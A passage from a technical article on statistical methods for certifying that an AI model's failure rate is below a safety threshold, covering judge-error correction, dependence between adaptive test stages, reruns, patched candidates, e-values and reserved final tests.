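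effective votes, and with this correlation even an unlimited panel could not exceed about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

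Kohli's main results come from language questions, but a test on comparing chatbot responses gave a similar figure of 2.0 votes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found shared errors among safety judges, who on some behaviours agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. A developer therefore should not treat a unanimous panel as a substitute for human labels.

### A test that allows for the judge's errors

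The developer can use human labels to estimate how often the judge errs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these labels to correct the estimated rate by inverting the formula for $p_J$ to find $p$. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in a certification test whose null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe.

The developer first collects a calibration set of responses labelled by both humans and the judge. If humans find 50 failures and 200 harmless responses, and the judge flags 45 of the failures and 4 of the harmless responses, the estimated TPR is 90% and the estimated FPR is 2%. A borderline candidate at the 5% threshold then has an estimated judged failure rate of $\hat q = 0.02 + 0.88 \times 0.05 = 0.064$, or 6.4%.

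The judge next scores a large set of new responses, say 2,000. The developer certifies the candidate if the judged failure rate is below

$$\hat q - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n_J} + p_0^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + (1-p_0)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

where $n_J$ is the number of responses that only the judge scores, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of failures and harmless responses in the calibration set. The first term under the root covers chance in the new responses, and the other two cover uncertainty about the judge. Here the limit is 4.6%. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the limit would be 5.5%. Even with unlimited judged responses, it would rise only to 4.8%, because the uncertainty from the 250 human labels would remain.

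In experiments with toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses, the test kept its false certification rate within the 5% limit. Feng and colleagues describe this as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem bounds this rate by 5% plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures or very small calibration sets. For example, if the judge caught all ten known failures, the formula would give a true positive rate of 100% with no uncertainty.

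The judge also has to be very accurate before the method saves any human work. Feng and colleagues derive a large-sample condition for their test to have more power than one that uses only the human labels. When the candidate's true failure rate is 1% and the threshold is 5%, a judge with a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 0.2% meets this condition, but a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% does not.

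Feng and colleagues suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds for cases with few failures, and a developer can use these to build an exact test. For example, the developer could allocate one percentage point of its 5% error allowance to the judge and four to the items. Suppose the judge catches all of 100 human-confirmed failures. The exact 99% lower confidence bound on its TPR is then 95.5%. At that bound, the judge would flag real failures in at least 4.77% of a borderline candidate's responses, so 66 items with no flagged real failures are enough for a certificate. If the judge caught only 90 of the 100, the developer would need about 80 items.

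False alarms would still block many good candidates, but humans can review the few responses the judge flags and clear the harmless ones. The limit on false certification then holds exactly if the human labels are right, the items are independent, and the judge catches this candidate's failures as often as it caught the 100 failures.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If a candidate fails 1% of items, humans would have to label about 10,000 of its responses to find 100 failures, so the developer would have to take most of the failures from other models. But a judge can be much more accurate on one model than on another. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by TPR minus FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler used one model's calibration data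 for both, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

Using too few labels from each candidate can also make the correction unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one part of the correction relied on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. A developer with a small labelling budget could wait until the first stage has eliminated some candidates, then have humans label responses only from those that remain.

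Clustering and judge error can also occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles both by resampling whole papers, which are its clusters, and redrawing the judge's error rates each time. The resulting intervals are approximate and rely on the assumption that the judge's error rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs of review comments. For an exact test, the developer can draw each of the 66 items from a different template and use calibration failures that are also independent of one another.

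## Dependence between stages

Even if each stage's p-value is valid on its own, a developer can exceed the 5% limit by combining the two. A combination test also needs the second p-value to be valid given everything the developer saw in the first stage, which is the p-clud condition. This condition fails if the second stage partly repeats the first, or if the developer could partly predict the second stage's results when choosing the design.

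### Running the same items again

If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and the developer reruns the first-stage items, the results are identical and $p_2 = p_1$. The product rule then certifies the candidate whenever $p_1^2 \le 0.0087$, or $p_1 \le 0.093$. With continuous p-values, a borderline candidate is certified 9.3% of the time. Under the equal-weight inverse normal rule, the combined score is $\sqrt{2}\,z_1$, so the candidate is certified whenever $p_1 \le 0.122$, which happens 12.2% of the time.

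In the running example, a clean record on 40 items, run twice, falls just short of certification under both rules. But 47 clean items run twice would be enough under the product rule, and 41 would be enough under the inverse normal rule, whereas an ordinary test needs 59 different items. Under the inverse normal rule with equal weights, each identical rerun raises any positive score further, so the false certification rate approaches 50% as the number of reruns grows.

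Reruns raise the false certification rate even more after the developer has selected a candidate. The closed test corrects the first-stage p-value for the number of candidates, but it relies on new items to expose a lucky winner, and rerunning the same items repeats the luck. Suppose the developer tests five independent borderline candidates, picks the best and reruns its items. With Bonferroni p-values and the product rule, the winner needs $5p_1^2 \le 0.0087$, or $p_1 \le 0.042$. At least one of the five candidates meets this threshold 19% of the time.

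Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much a checkpoint benefits from being scored on the same items used to select it. Across 75 training runs, they split each evaluation set in half, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points more accurate than the final one on the half used for selection, but only 0.05 points more accurate on the other half. They call the difference, 1.29 points after rounding, *same-item optimism*.

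A second selection rule, which used the prompts but not the correct answers, chose the checkpoint that agreed most often with the others. It still produced an optimism of 0.31 points, so hiding the correct answers during selection is not enough to make items reusable. These experiments measured accuracy on mathematics and commonsense questions. The optimism in a safety test would probably be fewer points, because failure rates near 5% vary less between samples, but it could still matter when the threshold is only 5%.

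### When the second stage repeats part of the first

Most models sample their answers, so a rerun can turn out differently. The two stages' results are then correlated but not identical. If the stage scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, their equally weighted sum has a variance of $1+\rho$ instead of 1. The true level of the inverse normal test is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}\right)$$

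The table gives this level for some possible second stages, with the same number of items in both stages.

| Second stage | Correlation between stages | True level |
|---|---|---|
| New items from new templates | 0 | 5.0% |
| One item per template in each stage, same templates, correlation of 0.3 within templates | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| Half of the items rerun, model always gives the same answer | 0.5 | 9.0% |
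| All items rerun, correlation of 0.74 between runs | 0.74 | 10.6% |
| Ten items per template in each stage, same templates, correlation of 0.3 within templates | 0.81 | 11.1% |
| All items rerun, model always gives the same answer | 1 | 12.2% |

The 0.74 is the median that Zhou and colleagues found for repeated runs of programming problems. Agents also tend to get the same outcome when they repeat a task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examined two models that each attempted 500 tasks ten times. One model had both successes and failures on 41% of the tasks, and the other on 35%. On the rest, all ten attempts had the same outcome.

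These levels assume that the developer always runs the same second stage. If it selects a candidate or changes the design after seeing the first results, the error can be larger, as in the example with five candidates. A developer that knew $\rho$ could raise the cutoff from 1.645 to $1.645\sqrt{1+\rho}$, which is 1.88 when $\rho = 0.3$. But this correction also requires fixing the second-stage design in advance, which the developer chose a combination test to avoid.

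Random reruns provide new evidence about a fixed set of items. Suppose the developer claims only that the candidate's average failure rate on 40 particular items is below 5%. If the average were 5%, a single run of the list would produce no failures at most 12.9% of the time, however much the failure rate varied between items. A second run is an independent test of the same claim, so the developer can combine the two results.

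The reruns cannot support a claim about the source of those items. If a candidate always fails 5% of the items in the source and never fails the others, a sample of 40 has a 12.9% chance of containing none of the items it fails. Every rerun of that sample will then be clean, however many the developer runs. To make a claim about the source, the developer has to draw new items. If it has used up a fixed benchmark and cannot obtain more items of the same kind, no statistical correction will help, and it has to limit its claim to the items in that benchmark.

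### New items from old templates

New test items repeat much of the first stage if they come from the same templates. Correcting each stage with the design effect does not solve this, because the correction ignores the templates the two stages share. With ten items per template in each stage, the correlation between the stages is $10 \times 0.3 / 3.7 = 0.81$, and the true level is 11.1% even though each stage's p-value is correct.

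The same problem occurs with rare failures and exact tests. The developer that changes its 93-item plan after 40 items then needs 28 more items without a failure if the first 40 had none, or 53 more if they had one. If items are independent, this procedure certifies a borderline candidate 4.8% of the time.

Suppose the first 40 items came from 40 different templates, and the developer spreads the second-stage items as evenly as possible over those templates. In the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.3, a template that produced one clean item produces another with probability 96.5% instead of 95%. After a clean first stage, the borderline candidate therefore passes all of the next 28 items 37% of the time instead of 24%, and its overall chance of a certificate rises to 7.9%.

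The developer can avoid this dependence by assigning each template to a single stage before testing begins. It can do the same with other sources of related items, such as attacks based on one idea or tasks that use one simulated environment. If it has too few templates to divide, it can limit its claim to those templates, as it could with a fixed list of items.

### Patients who have not yet had an event

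Clinical trials have a less obvious form of this problem when the outcome takes a long time to appear. In many cancer trials, the main outcome is how long patients live. When the sponsor looks at the interim results, many patients are still alive, and their deaths will count towards the second stage. The sponsor may already know which of these patients have growing tumours. Since tumour growth raises the risk of death, the sponsor can partly predict the second-stage results while still choosing that stage's design.

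For example, suppose most of the patients with growing tumours are in the control group. Many of them will soon die, and the new drug will look better for a while. A sponsor that expects this could end the trial just after those deaths. If the tumours were growing mainly in the treatment group, the sponsor could extend the trial until the bad period had passed. Schmidt and Danzer (2025), in *Confirmatory Adaptive Hypothesis Tests in Markovian Illness-Death Models*, trace this objection to a 2004 letter by Peter Bauer and Martin Posch. *Confirmatory adaptive group sequential designs for clinical trials with multiple time-to-event outcomes* (2023) explains that the problem comes from patients who joined before the interim analysis and have had no event by then.

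The usual adaptive tests for survival divide the data by date. Deaths before the interim analysis contribute to the first stage, and later deaths to the second. This is valid if the sponsor bases its interim decision only on the survival comparison at that point and on data from patients who have already died. The VALOR trial, which tested a leukaemia drug, met this condition. Its sponsor raised the target from 375 events to 562 when the results after 173 events looked promising. Magirr, Jaki and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Size Reassessment and Hypothesis Testing in Adaptive Survival Trials*, note that the test might not have controlled its error rate if disease progression had also influenced that decision.

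Magirr and colleagues examine an alternative they call *patient-wise separation*, in which each patient belongs to the stage in which they joined. The first p-value uses data from everyone who joined before the interim analysis, including any later deaths among them, and the second uses data only from new patients. The sponsor can then study all the interim data, because knowing who has a growing tumour does not help predict what will happen to people who have not yet joined. But the sponsor has to wait for the first p-value, so it cannot approve the drug at the interim analysis.

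The sponsor must also decide in advance when to stop counting deaths among the first-stage patients, either on a set date or after a set number of deaths. If it later extends the trial, it must ignore any further deaths among them. Regulators usually dislike discarding data, and the sponsor will be tempted to count those deaths anyway.

Magirr and colleagues calculate the worst-case error rate when a trial counts first-stage deaths that occur after the planned cutoff. They assume that the sponsor can use the interim data to predict exactly when the test statistic will peak, and that the sponsor ends the trial then. The error rate of a test with a nominal level of 2.5% can then reach 15.5%. This figure applies when the first stage has a weight of 0.9 and only a tenth of the first-stage deaths that could occur by the latest possible end of the trial have occurred by the planned cutoff.

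No sponsor has such perfect foresight, so 15.5% is an upper bound for an extreme design. For a more typical trial, which compared chemotherapy with and without radiotherapy, the upper bound was 4.4% if patients joined slowly and 6.0% if they joined quickly. The sponsor could count all the deaths and raise the cutoff to cover the worst case, but in this example the stricter cutoff usually reduced power by more than the additional deaths increased it.

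FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, warns that using data from patients without an event can raise the error rate even with adaptive tests. It suggests either following a fixed rule based only on the main outcome or separating patients by stage. A third option is to plan for more events from the start and allow early stopping.

Schmidt and Danzer propose another solution that uses all the data and does not need the worst-case cutoff. They model how patients move from stable disease to progression and death. The model assumes that a patient's risk of death after progression does not depend on how long ago the disease progressed. If that assumption is wrong, the test may not keep its stated error rate.

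### Unfinished agent runs

A developer that tests agents on long tasks can be in the same position as the sponsor. An agent that has found an administrator password but not yet used it has not failed, though someone reading the transcript might expect it to. If the developer uses such transcripts to plan the second stage and then counts the unfinished runs in that stage, the outcomes of those runs are not new evidence.

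Suppose the developer with the 93-item plan has 40 finished runs, all clean, and another 20 in progress. It needs 28 more clean runs. It reads the partial transcripts and, if all 20 look harmless, lets them finish and adds eight new runs. If any looks bad, it abandons all 20 and starts 28 new ones. If one of the first 40 runs had failed, it would follow the same procedure but need 53 more clean runs. If the partial transcripts reveal every coming failure, this procedure raises the false certification rate for a borderline candidate from 4.8% to 7.9%. If they reveal only half of the failures, with no false alarms, the rate is 6.8%.

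Partial transcripts can predict a run's outcome quite well. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on other agents' transcripts to predict whether an agent would complete its task. On SWE-bench Verified, the method could stop about 35% of runs early with 95% accuracy. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activations instead, and could predict eventual failure from the first round of interaction.

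*Last Step Matters* (2026), however, found that an agent's confidence partway through a long task is of limited use for predicting failure, partly because agents often change direction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues argue that many predictors mainly recognise hard tasks. They measured prediction on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used each task's difficulty but no information from the current run scored up to 0.945 across all tasks. When they compared successful and failed runs of the same task, monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in the run, although the signal became stronger later.

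This result does not make it safe to use unfinished runs, because a developer who has seen other candidates fail the remaining tasks could predict the outcomes without reading a transcript. All of these studies also concern predictions of whether an agent completes its task, and unsafe actions may be easier or harder to predict.

The developer can apply patient-wise separation by assigning each run to the stage in which it started. In the example, all 60 runs would belong to the first stage. If none of them fails, the 93-item plan leaves a level of 50.4% for the second stage, and 14 new clean runs complete the certificate. The developer then needs 74 clean runs instead of 68, but it may read every partial transcript before it plans the new runs.

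The rule is easier to follow for agents than for patients, because the developer can limit steps or time in advance and wait until every run has ended. If the developer abandons a first-stage run, it should count that run as a failure. It should not follow early-stopping methods in recording a predicted pass as a real one, because predictions that are wrong 5% of the time could hide as many failures as a 5% threshold allows.

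### Items chosen because of earlier failures

After the first stage, the developer knows which items the candidate failed, and this can influence the choice of new items. In the example with 40 templates, suppose the developer leaves a template that produced a failure out of the second stage, perhaps because it considers the template flawed. The chance of certifying a borderline candidate then rises from 7.9% to 9.3%. If the template really is flawed, the developer can drop it from the claim for every candidate and start again with new items, but it cannot simply keep the rest of the first-stage results.

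Retrying only the failed items is worse. Suppose a developer runs 59 items, reruns each failure once and counts the item as passed if the second attempt succeeds. With a correlation of 0.74 between runs, a borderline candidate repeats a failure about 75% of the time and ends with no failures in 10.4% of tests, about twice the stated level. If the runs of an item were independent, it would end with no failures in 86% of tests, because almost every failure would disappear on the second attempt. Here, the error grows as the rerun provides more new information, because the developer reruns the failures but never the passes. The first outcome of each item therefore has to count, and no later correction can repair the error unless the developer has kept the original results.

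Red-teamers usually look for more failures near the ones they have found. If the resulting second-stage items are harder for the candidate than a random sample, false certificates become less likely. But the developer cannot be sure that they are harder. An attack that worked once may work less often after small changes, so a test full of such variants could be easier than a random sample. Even if the items are harder, their failure rate no longer describes the source that the developer named before testing.

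The developer can keep both kinds of test by separating them. For the certificate, it draws items at random from the named source, whatever happened in the first stage. It uses the targeted items to understand the failures, decide whether to drop the candidate, or test a separate claim about attacks of that kind.

### Candidates patched between the stages

A developer that finds a failure will often want to fix it. Suppose it tests candidate A on 40 items, trains a patched version, A′, and runs the second stage on A′. If the developer combines the results from both stages and the test rejects, it has rejected only the hypothesis that A and A′ are both unsafe. It can conclude only that at least one of them is safe, and that could be A, which it no longer intends to release.

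Suppose A is perfectly safe and passes its 40 items, but the developer then patches it to reduce refusals, and the patched model, A′, is borderline. Because A passed, A′ has to pass fewer items to be certified. The product rule requires 53 more, and A′ has a 6.6% chance of passing them all. The equal-weight inverse normal rule requires 42, which raises the chance to 11.6%. The 93-item plan requires only 28, and the false certification rate for A′ is then 23.8%.

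The combination would support a claim about A′ if the patch could never turn a safe model into an unsafe one. A developer can assume this, but the test does not check it, and patches can have side effects. A developer that was sure of the patch would also have little need for the second stage.

The simplest alternative is to test A′ on 59 new items and ignore the first stage. That test is valid for A′ alone, but the developer must also account for the choice of whether to patch. Suppose the developer keeps A after a clean first stage and certifies it if 28 more items are clean, but otherwise patches it and gives A′ the 59-item test. If A and every possible patch are borderline, the chance of a false certificate is 7.3%, because the developer uses the generous second-stage level after a good first stage without accepting the strict level after a bad one.

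A closed test avoids this by including the joint hypothesis that both versions are unsafe. To certify A′, the developer has to reject, at the 5% level and using only new items, the hypothesis that A′ is unsafe, and also reject the joint hypothesis with the combination test. Under the product rule, A′ needs 59 clean items if A had no failures in the first 40, 75 if A had one failure, and 85 if A had two. Poor results for A make the joint hypothesis harder to reject, but A's results never count as evidence that A′ is safe.

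Patches also make it riskier to reuse items. If the developer trained A′ on the first-stage transcripts, A′ may have learned to handle exactly those prompts. Even pass/fail results can be enough feedback to overfit a test. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer that submitted 50 modifications of a medical-style prediction model for testing on the same 100 observations. The original model was already as good as possible, so none of the modifications was acceptable. The developer learned only whether each modification had passed, and used these results to search for ones that suited the test data. When each modification was given an ordinary test at the 10% level, at least one was approved in 75% of the simulations.

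Feng and colleagues keep the error rate at 10% by limiting what the developer learns and counting every hypothesis it might have tested. If the developer sees only "pass" or "fail", its next modification can depend only on that history, so $T$ rounds of testing allow at most $2^T-1$ different hypotheses, or seven for three rounds. A developer that divides a 5% error allowance equally among the seven needs 97 clean items, and can use the same ones in every round. If it stops at the first pass, only three hypotheses can arise and 80 clean items are enough, compared with 240 if each round used a new set of 80.

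Dividing the error allowance equally across many rounds makes each test very strict. Feng and colleagues recover some power by passing on the allowance from successful modifications and by using the similarity between successive versions. In a simulation with 15 rounds and mostly good modifications, equal division led to two approvals on average, while their best method led to 5.5.

These methods suit a developer that has few test items and patches its model without seeing the failures. They do not help a developer that reads the first-stage transcripts to find out what went wrong, because the transcripts contain far more information than pass/fail results. That developer needs to test the patched model on new items, built from templates it did not use to make the patch.

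## E-values and a reserved final test as alternatives

Combination tests work best with a few large stages. A developer that reallocates its items in ten equal batches needs 240 clean items under the inverse normal rule, and one that patches its models after reading the transcripts has to discard much of what it has learned. *E-values* suit a developer that reallocates often, because it can check the results after every item. If a developer wants to experiment freely, a *reserved final test* works well because the certificate depends only on that test's results.

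### Betting against the unsafe hypothesis

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, explain it as the winnings from a bet. Suppose the developer starts with \$1 and bets that candidate A is safe. Each item that A passes multiplies the money by $0.99/0.95 = 1.042$, and each failure multiplies it by $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$. These multipliers are likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the result is at a failure rate of 1% than at 5%. For a borderline candidate, the average multiplier is

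$$0.95 \times \frac{0.99}{0.95} + 0.05 \times \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 1$$

so the bet is fair. If A fails 10% of items, the average multiplier is 0.958, and the developer tends to lose money.

The developer multiplies the results together as it goes and certifies A once the product reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level. By *Ville's inequality*, an unsafe candidate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that threshold. Suppose the developer starts with \$1 and stops betting as soon as it has \$20. If the game is fair, no stopping rule can raise the average final amount above \$1. But if the developer reached \$20 more than 5% of the time, those wins alone would bring the average above \$1. The developer can therefore stop at any time, without planning the number of looks.

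This is the earlier single-candidate sequential test with the lower boundary removed, so certifying a model with no failures again takes 73 items, compared with 59 in a fixed test. The fixed test is equivalent to betting all the money on each item. Each pass then multiplies the money by $1/0.95$, which gives more than \$20 after 59 passes, but a single failure leaves nothing. With the more cautious bet, the developer can still certify A after one failure in 113 items or two in 153.

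The table compares three tests that stop after 153 items at the latest.

| Test | Chance of certifying a borderline candidate | Chance of certifying a good candidate (true rate 1%) | Average number of items for the good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 items, up to three failures allowed | 4.9% | 93% | 153 |
| Ordinary p-value after every item | 10.6% | 95% | 84 |
| E-value after every item | 4.1% | 84% | 105 |

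The e-value test saves about a third of the items on average but certifies fewer good candidates than the fixed test. Sokolova and Sokolov found a similar loss of power when they simulated a drug trial with 20 planned looks at the data. A group sequential test detected a real effect in 86.1% of trials, compared with 72.3% for an e-value test. When they monitored the trial continuously, the e-value test had more power.

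### Choosing the bet

The developer must choose the multipliers before it sees the items they apply to. A poor choice does not raise the error rate, but it can make the test very slow. Sokolova and Sokolov estimate the average number of observations by dividing $\ln(1/\alpha)$ by the average growth in the logarithm of the money. With the 1% bet, a candidate with a true failure rate of 1% needs about 121 items. For a candidate with a true failure rate of 2.5%, the average growth is almost zero, so the developer may wait a very long time even though the candidate is safe. A bet designed for a 2.5% rate would certify that candidate after about 375 items on average, but it needs 116 items even when none fail.

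*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which tests the reliability of systems of AI agents, gives an example in which a badly chosen bet takes 28 times as long as the best one. It recommends dividing the initial money among several bets. A developer that puts 50 cents on the 1% bet and 50 cents on the 2.5% bet always has at least half of what the better bet alone would have earned. With this split, a clean record needs 84 items instead of 73.

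A similar bet works for comparing the candidate with a deployed model on the same items, where $\delta$ is again the margin that makes the candidate unsafe. For each item, let $D$ be 1 if only the deployed model fails, −1 if only the candidate fails, and 0 otherwise. If the candidate is unsafe, the multiplier $1 + \lambda(D + \delta)$ averages at most 1, where $\lambda$, the size of the bet, is at most $1/(1-\delta)$. The developer doesn't need to know either model's failure rate or how often the two fail together.

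### How e-values relate to combination tests

Brannath and Fischer prove that e-value tests and adaptive designs based on conditional error functions are formally equivalent. Let $A$ be the level that the first stage leaves for the second, and let $\psi$ be 1 if the developer certifies the candidate at the end and 0 if it does not. The two stages then correspond to the e-values

$$E_1 = \frac{A}{\alpha}, \qquad E_2 = \frac{\psi}{A}$$

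Their product is $\psi/\alpha$, which is 20 if the candidate passes and 0 if it doesn't. In the running example, 40 clean items under the 93-item plan leave a level of 25.0%, so the developer has \$5. The developer then bets all of it on the second stage and either ends with \$20 or loses everything.

The conversion also works in the other direction, from an e-value to the level of a fixed test. With the 1% bet, 40 clean items turn \$1 into \$5.21. Multiplying 5.21 by 5% gives 26%, which the developer can use as the level of an ordinary fixed test. That test needs 27 more clean items, or 52 more items if one failure is allowed, whereas continuing with the 1% bet would take 33 more clean items. A developer can therefore use e-values while it is still shifting items between candidates, then finish with a fixed test once it has chosen one.

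The methods differ mainly in purpose. A combination test aims to use the whole 5% allowance for false certification, so a developer that fails the final stage cannot continue testing. An e-value test usually ends with some evidence that can be carried into further testing. If the developer's budget runs out when the e-value is 12, it can publish that value and resume the test next month.

The developer can also choose the significance level after seeing the result. If it stops with \$100, it can report a level of 1%, whereas the level of an ordinary test cannot be lowered afterwards. The guarantee then applies to a weighted average, in which a false certificate at the 1% level counts five times as much as one at 5%.

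According to Brannath and Fischer, this flexibility has an unavoidable drawback. An e-value test that can end with an e-value above $1/\alpha$ must have a false certification rate below $\alpha$. A developer who knows the distribution of the test's results for a borderline candidate can often construct a combination test that certifies whenever the e-value test does, and in some other cases too.

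### Multiplying and averaging under dependence

*E-values* (2019) notes that the product of two independent e-values is also an e-value. When results arrive one after another, the e-values don't have to be independent; each new one only needs an expected value of at most 1 given everything the developer has already seen. A combination test requires essentially the same of a second-stage p-value, and e-values fail in the same situations.

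Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a given item, and the developer runs the same 40 items twice. If the model passes every item, the product of the two e-values is $5.21 \times 5.21 = 27$, and the developer certifies the model. A borderline candidate has a 12.9% chance of being certified this way. The same repeated record would fall just short of certification under both standard combination rules, so e-values are no safer here.

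Items built from the same template cause a similar error. Bhardwaj and colleagues say their test needs no independence assumption, because its null hypothesis restricts only the success rate on each item given earlier results. But a candidate that fails 5% of items overall can still be very likely to pass the next item if it has passed others from the same template. In the beta-binomial model with ten items per template and a correlation of 0.3, a borderline candidate that has passed nine items from a template fails the tenth only about 1% of the time. It passes all of the first 73 items 19% of the time, compared with 2.4% if the items are independent.

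*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) also defines its unsafe hypothesis by the expected result given the past. It limits the chance of ever certifying a setting of a language-model system before that setting becomes safe. The proof requires that a setting, once safe, stays safe for the rest of the period. A developer that kept updating the model could not assume this.

Averaging e-values is valid under any dependence between them, because the average of quantities with expected values of at most 1 also has an expected value of at most 1. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) reports that the arithmetic mean is essentially the best symmetric rule for e-values with arbitrary dependence, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) recommends the plain or weighted mean in this case. However, averaging cannot turn two weak stages into a certificate, because an average can reach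 20 only if at least one of the e-values already has. For example, two e-values of 5.21 still average 5.21.

Averaging is more useful within templates. The developer can average the multipliers of the ten items from one template and multiply only the averages of different templates. This also allows a larger bet, because a single failure no longer reduces the product to zero. If the developer bets everything on each item, a template with one failure in ten has an average multiplier of $0.9/0.95 = 0.947$. A candidate with an independent 1% chance of failing each item then earns a certificate after about 74 templates on average, compared with 121 if the developer draws one item per template and uses the 1% bet. Averaging requires about six times as many items, but this makes sense if new templates are harder to obtain than model runs.

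### E-values with several candidates

Averages can also replace the Bonferroni test in closed testing. The developer keeps a separate account for each candidate and rejects a joint hypothesis when the average account of the candidates it covers reaches 20. This remains valid even if the candidates fail on the same items. Brannath and Fischer cite a proof that, for any method of merging e-values under arbitrary dependence, some weighted average does at least as well.

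In the example with candidates A, B and C, the 40 first-stage items leave A with \$5.21, B with \$1.00 and C with less than one cent. The developer can reject the hypothesis that all three are unsafe only if the accounts add up to \$60. If the developer runs only A from then on, A needs 59 more clean items to reach that total.

The developer can switch between candidates after every item, for any reason, without changing these totals. It doesn't need to set batch weights in advance or follow an auxiliary design, but it still has to draw new items whose outcomes the earlier results don't help predict.

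### Auditing and evaluation with e-values

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-values for audits in which the auditor looks for weak spots and chooses each test case after seeing the last result. Such a search cannot estimate a model's average failure rate, because the auditor deliberately picks hard cases. Zhou and colleagues therefore test two other claims. The "model's null" is that the model performs acceptably on every group of inputs above a minimum size, and rejecting it shows that the model has a weakness. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will find a weak group within a set budget, and rejecting it means that the model has passed this particular audit.

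One experiment used a simulated system that answered science questions and was weak in chemistry. An auditor that already knew about this weakness could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 answers. The best method without this knowledge used each result to decide where to look next and to update its bets. Auditors with a fixed sampling strategy often passed the faulty system.

Zhou and colleagues also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but its accuracy in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. They set the threshold at 83%. The adaptive auditor had no access to the categories, but it still concentrated on the weak ones.

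For a safety certificate, how well the auditor searches for weak groups matters more than the 5% error limit. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing the audit shows that a system has no weak groups only if the auditor would eventually find any that exist, and only as the budget grows without limit. They also prove that no valid test can usefully pass a system before the auditor has spent its budget.

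*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-values to estimate a model's average score from a fixed pool of items, with intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks them. It uses a smaller model to predict the results and favors items where its prediction is likely to be wrong. It then adjusts each result's weight for the item's chance of being chosen, so this preference doesn't bias the estimate. On three benchmarks, it reached an interval five percentage points wide with 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard e-value method with random sampling. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it needed 3,242 labels instead of 8,144.

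The paper also tests an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which divides the items into groups and keeps revising them as results arrive. Its proof assumes the groups are fixed. In a simulation designed to expose this gap, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS.

CELEUS would not suit the running example. Its guarantee covers the source of the items only if the developer fixed the model before drawing the pool at random. It also adds a margin for the difference between the pool and the source. With the paper's settings, this margin is about 0.6 percentage points for a pool of 68,000 items but 4.7 points for a pool of 1,000. At a 5% threshold, a 4.7-point margin would leave almost no room for sampling error, even for a model with no failures.

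### Explore first, then test once

The simplest alternative is a reserved final test, which needs no new statistics. The developer sets aside some items that nobody may use until the end and experiments freely on the rest. It may rerun those other items, read transcripts, patch the model or abandon the allocation plan. It then freezes one candidate, runs the reserved items once and applies the exact binomial test. With 59 reserved items and no failures, it certifies the candidate at the 5% level. The test still controls the error rate for the selected model, provided the reserved items are independent of everything that led to the choice.

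The number of checkpoints tried doesn't affect the size of the reserved final test either. A developer that compares 100 checkpoints and freezes one still needs 59 clean items. If it instead tracked a separate e-value for each checkpoint, the selected one would need up to 185 clean items in total.

The developer may also freeze several candidates and choose among those that pass. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) applies this to 24 language model configurations (six checkpoints, each with two system prompts and two sampling settings). Three AI judges score each response from 0 to 100. The developer first uses 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each configuration, a score that fewer than 10% of its responses should fall below. It then draws 2,500 new prompts and tests the null hypothesis that 10% or more of the responses fall below the floor. This null hypothesis has the same form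 as the unsafe hypothesis, with a threshold of 10%.

To account for the 24 tests, StepCOPS uses the Holm procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with 5%/24, the next with 5%/23, and so on until one is too large. It never certifies fewer candidates than Bonferroni. In a worked example, the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.0029. That candidate fails under Bonferroni, where the threshold is 0.0021, but passes under Holm, where the threshold at that step is 0.0033. It has the highest certified floor, so using Holm instead of Bonferroni changes which model the developer deploys.

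In 500 repeated trials, the selected model's floor was correct 96.4% of the time, against a target of 95%. Holm certified 10.8 configurations per trial on average, and Bonferroni 7.4. StepCOPS certified nothing acceptable in 2.4% of trials. The configuration with the best average score ranked 18th by its lower tail, so selecting on averages would have favoured a model that gave very bad responses more often.

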